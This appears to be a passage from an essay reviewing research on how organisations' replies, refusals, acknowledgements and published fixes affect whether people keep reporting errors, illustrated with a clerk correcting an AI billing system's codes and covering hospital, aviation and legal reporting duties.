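In *Idea Rejected, Tie Formed* (2019), Henning Piezunka and Linus Dahlander studied 70,159 organisations that had asked outsiders for ideas, and the 1,336,154 people who sent them. Eighty-eight per cent of first-time contributors got no answer. They were less likely to send a second idea than people whose first idea the organisation rejected, even when the rejection gave no reason.

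*In Crowdsourcing, You Have to Know How to Say “No Thanks”*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, suggests why an explicit "no" can leave a contributor more hopeful about her next idea than no answer at all. People who hear nothing may first wonder whether their message arrived, and later whether the company thinks they are worth a reply. A refusal settles both doubts and suggests that the company is interested in hearing from them.

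However, the organisations chose whom to answer. They may have replied more often to people with nearly usable ideas, and those people may also have been more likely to have another one. Silence could also discourage the insurance clerk more than it discourages these contributors, because she keeps seeing the error she reported.

### Giving a reason and discussing the idea

People were more likely to return after a refusal that included an explanation than after one that didn't. These refusals worked best when their style resembled the contributor's, such as a formal answer to a formal suggestion. INSEAD Knowledge also reports that the "informational content" of a refusal made no difference, which seems to contradict the finding about explanations.

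The researchers use "informational content" to mean how far a reply engages with the particular idea, which resolves the contradiction. A company could tell thousands of people that it has no budget for new products this year, giving each of them a reason without discussing anyone's idea. On this reading, people are more likely to return if they get a reason, but it doesn't matter much whether the company wrote it specially for them. Addressing them by name made no difference either.

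A specific answer may still improve what people send next. In *Are you judging me or my idea?*, Lehmann, Beretta and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,143 ideas that shopfloor workers at a car company submitted over five years, and ran an online experiment. When the company explained constructively why it wouldn't use an idea, the same person's later ideas were more likely to succeed. The effect was weaker when the explanation was hard to read. Comments aimed at the person, such as "Thank you for your idea", had diminishing returns, and Lehmann and colleagues advise companies to leave them out of refusals.

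Piezunka and Dahlander measured whether people came back, while Lehmann and colleagues measured how good their later ideas were, so both findings can be right. Giving a specific reason in the reply probably matters more for error reports than for ideas, because the clerk, for example, can stop miscoding late home visits only if somebody tells her about the contract clause.

A specific reason could also affect which errors she reports. Two of her first four reports succeeded, but the vendor ignored the next three, which lowered her P to 2/7, and she stopped commenting. If the vendor had explained that all three comments were about codes fixed by the contract, she could have counted those failures only against contract codes. Her P for ordinary mistakes would still be 2/4, so P × B would be 5, more than her effort of 3, and she would keep reporting them. She would also stop sending comments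 about contract codes, which the vendor would have to refuse anyway. An apology about this year's budget wouldn't help her tell the two kinds of error apart.

Some evidence for explanations of this kind comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. The site closes questions that don't meet its standards, which discourages newcomers. In *Rejecting and Retaining New Contributors in Open Knowledge Collaboration*, Aaltonen and Wattal (2020) compared people before and after the site changed how it presented these rejections. They found that the new presentation made rejected contributors more likely to stay.

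People who asked a question shortly before the new presentation should be much like those who asked shortly after, so this is better evidence than comparing people whom companies chose to answer with those they didn't. But anything else that changed at the same time would look like an effect of the new presentation. Stack Overflow (2019) announced what was probably the same redesign that December, and it affected every type of notice on the site at once, including those on locked posts.

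Temple University's *If at first you don't succeed, try, try again?* (2025) reports that better explanations raised retention by about 21.7 percentage points, a surprisingly large effect for a rewritten notice. The researchers also surveyed potential users about sample rejections, and the article doesn't make clear whether the figure comes from the survey or from the site's records. An insurer may not see a gain that large from rewriting its replies.

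### When the wording of a refusal changed little

In a more recent field experiment, the type of refusal hardly affected what people did. Schaarschmidt, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Side Of Platform-Based Idea Contests*, compared refusals that explained the decision with non-committal and rude ones, among 315 people in a real design contest with several rounds. The type of refusal affected people's emotions at first, but less so as they got used to it.

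Schaarschmidt and colleagues compared refusals with one another, so their result is consistent with the finding that refusals are better than silence, but it casts doubt on the claim that explanations help. The difference may arise because people who enter a contest know that only a few can win, so losing surprises them little and leaves little damage for an explanation to repair. The clerk has better grounds for expecting her vendor to fix a real error, so a refusal without a reason should lower her P more.

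The experiment could also have missed an effect, because only 113 people remained in one later round and 87 in another. If those 87 were split evenly among the three types of refusal, a difference had to be about three quarters of a standard deviation or larger for the researchers to have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The people most put off by a rude refusal may also have already left.

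In Andrieu and colleagues' online experiments, by contrast, people who heard nothing were more willing to make further suggestions than people who were repeatedly refused. But they had waited only minutes, and a contributor who has heard nothing for six months can hardly still expect a decision. The participants who were refused also got four refusals within a quarter of an hour, whereas Piezunka and Dahlander looked at what people did after their first.

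People who report an error probably treat silence as an ordinary wait at first, and at some point find it more discouraging than a refusal. Researchers could find that point by randomly assigning reports to be answered after a day, a week, a month or not at all, and seeing who reports again.

Rotterdam School of Management describes research by Deichmann, who found that employees whose first suggestion failed were more likely to make another than those whose first suggestion succeeded. People became less likely to continue only after about 27 rejections. The reporting rule predicts the opposite for a first failure. Perhaps the successful employees had already got the change they wanted, while the others still had a problem to solve. Few people are likely to make 27 failed suggestions, so that figure probably describes an unusually persistent group. Those who came back after a rejection were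 also more likely to have their next idea rejected, so more suggestions didn't necessarily mean more good ones.

How a manager turns down a suggestion may affect employees' fear of speaking up as well as their sense that it is futile. Hamstra, Guzman and colleagues (2024), in *Turning down employee voice with humour*, followed 343 employees whose suggestions a supervisor had recently turned down. Employees whose supervisors used humour were more willing to speak up again, apparently because they felt safer. They also felt more influential, although the researchers had expected the opposite. A software vendor would find this difficult to copy in an automatic email, and a clerk who has corrected the same code sixty times might not welcome humour.

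### Acknowledgements and status updates

Some AI products don't confirm that feedback has arrived. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback on them. Most of the products gave no indication of what would happen to people's feedback, and some displayed only a tick that faded. People usually couldn't look up what they had already sent, so a user like the clerk would have no record of her sixty corrections unless she kept one.

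Frik and colleagues worked with eBay to design a better form and tested it in one-hour sessions with 13 eBay users. Some users doubted that product teams would read their feedback or fix what they reported. After trying the form, users were more confident that the company would pay attention, because the form seemed designed specifically for AI problems. Several also took a short thank-you message as a sign that eBay would take their feedback seriously. Others thought that ready-made categories made a report more likely to reach the right people.

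A form can raise P before anyone has answered a report. But the users tested a mock-up with invented problems, and Frik and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone reported again after a real report went unanswered. They recommend assuring users that the company will take feedback seriously, even though it is unlikely to reply individually. A company should give that assurance only if somebody reads the feedback, because otherwise it is practising something close to pseudo voice.

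Frik and colleagues recommend thanking people when they send something, to confirm that it has arrived. Lehmann and colleagues advise leaving "Thank you for your idea" out of the later message that refuses an idea, where thanks can take the place of a reason. The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to different messages.

People seem to like being invited to give feedback. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) asked 1,503 people in the United States to mark words they liked or disliked in statements about generative AI. People disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes, and responded better to wording that encouraged them to check results and give feedback. People who like an invitation may still not accept it, though, and if it does bring in more reports, more people can feel ignored.

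There is little evidence that status updates keep people reporting. Lehmann and colleagues found no significant evidence that the timing of feedback changed its effect on later ideas, but they studied feedback on a decision rather than updates on an unfinished case.

An update should help most if the clerk learns something from it that she couldn't have worked out herself, such as that the vendor has reproduced the error and plans to fix it in March. She can check in April whether the vendor fixed it. If she gets a monthly "under review" message, she learns nothing new after the first one, and she will probably start to count the report as a failure, just as she would have without the messages.

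### Programmes in hospitals and aviation

Hospitals have tried giving staff more feedback, usually together with other changes. In *Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (2007), Evans and colleagues compared ten hospital units in South Australia that received a package of changes with ten that didn't. The package included training, a one-page form, a telephone line for reports and better feedback. Wards that received it gained about 60 reports per 10,000 bed days relative to the comparison units, and emergency departments gained about 40 per 10,000 visits.

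These are substantial increases, but the trial can't show how much the feedback contributed. The short form alone could have had a large effect, since staff in Kuwait complained about long forms almost as often as about missing feedback. Evans and colleagues also didn't assign units to the package at random. They counted reports per bed day, so some of the increase may have come from training that helped staff recognise more incidents, even if staff reported the same share of the incidents they recognised.

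In American aviation, the acknowledgement of a safety report is itself useful to the person who sent it. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the strip of the form that identifies the sender, stamps it and returns it. A pilot who accidentally broke a rule can use the strip to prove that she reported the incident promptly, which generally protects her from a penalty. NASA also publishes lessons from the reports in a monthly newsletter.

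The strip lowers the risk of reporting, which is part of C in the reporting rule, so it mainly reduces fear. The system is therefore weak evidence about the effect of feedback, because a pilot may report for the protection and never read the newsletter. An employer could do something similar by promising not to count a clerk's overrides against her if she explains them. She would then benefit from explaining them even if the vendor ignored her comments.

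### Visible fixes and published summaries

People have the clearest reason to report again when they can see that an earlier report led to something. The evidence for this, from Kampala and FixMyStreet, is stronger than the evidence for acknowledgements or status updates, although in both cases people could also see for themselves whether the city had dealt with the problem. Users of an AI system may not notice an improvement unless someone points it out, and a message such as "we changed this rule because of your comment" takes little time to send once the vendor has made the change.

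An organisation can also publish what it has learned from everyone's reports. In their proposal for pooling reports about AI systems, Dai and colleagues list two ways to stay in touch with people: public notices of the problems found and the changes made, and direct contact with those who reported them. They leave open how far either would keep people involved.

They do give a reason to think summaries could help. A person who has one bad experience with an AI system often can't tell whether the system is faulty or the problem was a one-off. Dai and colleagues describe FairFare, a project that collects data on what ride-hailing drivers earn. Its statistics confirmed what drivers had suspected, helped them organise and influenced legislation. A clerk who learns that forty colleagues have corrected the same code will also be surer that she is right, and may think her own report will count for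 more.

A single report can matter even if nobody acts on it alone. In the American database of suspected vaccine side effects, officials look for problems that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Analysis of these reports helped establish that the heart inflammation linked to COVID-19 vaccines mainly affected younger men. Somebody who had reported one such case could learn from the published result that her report was part of the evidence, although nobody had investigated it separately.

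A summary may also encourage reports from people who have never made one. In Buenos Aires, neighbours complained more after seeing the city repair pavements that other residents had complained about, and a list of fixed errors might have a similar effect on a clerk's colleagues. But a list of errors the vendor hasn't fixed could produce the frustration effect that Folger found, because everyone would see how many others agreed with them. Some people would also stop reporting an error once they saw it on the list. That does no harm if the vendor only needs to know that the error exists, but it does if the vendor uses the number of reports to decide what to fix first. An insurer with many offices could test these effects by sending the list to half of them at random.

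### Legal duties to reply

Some laws already require organisations to answer certain reports. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law they learn about through their work. The EU's Digital Services Act covers notices people send to online services about illegal content. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to provide an anonymous channel for employees who work on severe safety risks.

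| | First reply | Later reply | Must it give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Directive, reports within an organisation | Acknowledgement within seven days | Feedback within three months of the acknowledgement | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, notices about illegal content | Confirmation of receipt without undue delay | The service's decision, without undue delay | Not to the person who sent the notice |
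| SB 53, reports by safety staff | No separate deadline | Monthly updates on the investigation and any action | No |

Only the Directive requires something like an explained refusal. It defines feedback as information about what the organisation has done or plans to do, and the grounds for it. Under the Digital Services Act, a service must give reasons to a person whose content it restricts, but it only has to tell someone whose notice it rejects what it decided and how to challenge the decision. SB 53 requires regular updates, but for several months these could contain nothing more than a statement that the report is being looked into.

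These duties don't cover most AI errors. A wrong billing code is not normally a breach of EU law or illegal content, and it is not the kind of catastrophic risk that SB 53 addresses. A user who reports a wrong but lawful chatbot answer has no right to a reply under any of the three laws. An employer could still apply the Directive's deadlines to ordinary error reports, though three months is a long time for someone who sees the same error every day.

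There is little public evidence of how well organisations comply. In March 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered five member states to pay penalties for failing to bring the Directive into national law on time, but this doesn't show how often employers answer reports. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it unnecessarily difficult to report illegal content, which is little evidence of whether people who do report it get an answer. SB 53 requires a developer to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, but not to publish how many monthly updates it sent.

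Even full compliance would not show whether these replies keep people reporting. Countries brought the Directive into force at different times, so researchers with access to company hotlines could compare how often people made a second report before and after the deadlines applied. But few people witness more than one serious breach at work. The same laws also protect people who report from retaliation, so repeat reports might increase because people are less afraid rather than because the replies are better.

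### The cost of answering everyone

A popular product can attract more reports than its staff can answer one by one. Suppose an insurer's clerks send 400 reports a month and a good answer takes ten minutes to write. Answering each report separately would take about 67 hours. If the 400 reports describe 25 different problems, staff could write all 25 answers in about four hours, and software could send each answer to everyone who reported that problem.

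Grouping reports as Dai and colleagues propose would therefore make it easier to reply as well as to spot patterns. Piezunka and Dahlander's results suggest that people don't need a personal letter, and a shared answer can still explain the specific error, as Lehmann and colleagues recommend. The grouping has to be accurate, though, because a clerk who gets an answer about somebody else's problem will have good reason to think nobody read her comment.

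Machine-written reports make the volume problem worse, because they take almost no effort to send but just as long to check. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports to the project were "AI slop". Only about 5 per cent of all the reports had described genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four people might each spend half an hour or more on a single report. The project stopped paying rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026.

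This is a good reason not to promise a considered answer to every anonymous message, but it doesn't excuse an employer from answering its own staff. The insurer knows who its clerks are and roughly how many errors they can see in a day. A project open to everyone has to be more selective. It could ask for steps that reproduce the fault before a person reads the report, or give priority to people whose earlier reports were accurate. Favoring proven reporters would disadvantage newcomers, whose P is also based on the least experience.

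INSEAD Knowledge points out that companies can also use silence on purpose, to discourage contributors they would rather not hear from. This would work badly as a filter for error reports. Someone who spends half an hour describing a real fault loses more effort when she is ignored, so she will give up sooner than someone who lets a program write her reports and can continue indefinitely with almost no effort.

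AI can also help people write better reports, which leaves less for staff to clarify later. In *FeedAIde*, Ebrahimi Pourasad, Saghiri and Maalej (2026) tested a tool that looks at a user's screen, suggests what she may want to report and asks two follow-up questions. They tried it in an app for gym employees. The app had around 20 active users, who had sent two reports in over a year through its ordinary feedback form. Two experts assessed 54 reports written with either the tool or the old form and found those written with the tool better, particularly in completeness.

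The participants were recreating known problems at the researchers' request, so the test doesn't show whether the tool would get people to report more often. The two reports in a year also don't show why people used the old form so little, since employees sometimes reported problems in person. A follow-up question may also mislead users, because the tool's AI model is instructed that the user doesn't know they are communicating with an AI. A clerk who thinks a colleague has just asked her two thoughtful questions will expect that colleague to act on her answers.

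### Records that name the reporter

An organisation needs a way to reach someone to tell her what became of her report, and the record this creates may deter her from reporting. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, discuss this problem for companies that want to collect their employees' knowledge of where rules fail, so that AI systems can use it. Technicians have long told each other stories about such failures. Li and Zhao argue that people may become less candid when the company turns these stories into permanent, dated records that can be traced to them. They present no data on how often this happens.

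They also warn that an AI system can look finished when people have only stopped mentioning its failures. Suppose a company reviews T cases in a row without learning of any new kind of problem. If the cases are independent and typical of those to come, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a new problem in the next case is no higher than

1 − 0.05^(1/T)

If 100 cases pass with no new problem reported, that is compatible with new problems in up to about 3 per cent of cases, assuming staff report every one. If they report only one in ten, the limit rises to nearly 30 per cent.

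Anonymous reporting addresses the fear but makes it harder to reply. NASA accepts this trade-off. After it returns the strip, it no longer knows whom to tell about a result, so it relies on its newsletter. Channels with an anonymous inbox, like the one the EU's AI Office runs for whistleblowers, let people read replies without giving their names.

Not everyone wants to give ordinary feedback anonymously. When Frik and colleagues showed eBay users a switch for withholding their user ID, a few doubted that it would work. Most weren't very concerned about being identifiable, and some preferred to be identifiable so that eBay could contact them with questions. But these were customers commenting on shopping features, who didn't risk annoying a team leader. An employer could let each clerk choose between a signed comment and an anonymous one with a case number, and reply to both kinds. In a small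 office, however, a comment about physiotherapy codes may identify the clerk even if she doesn't sign it.
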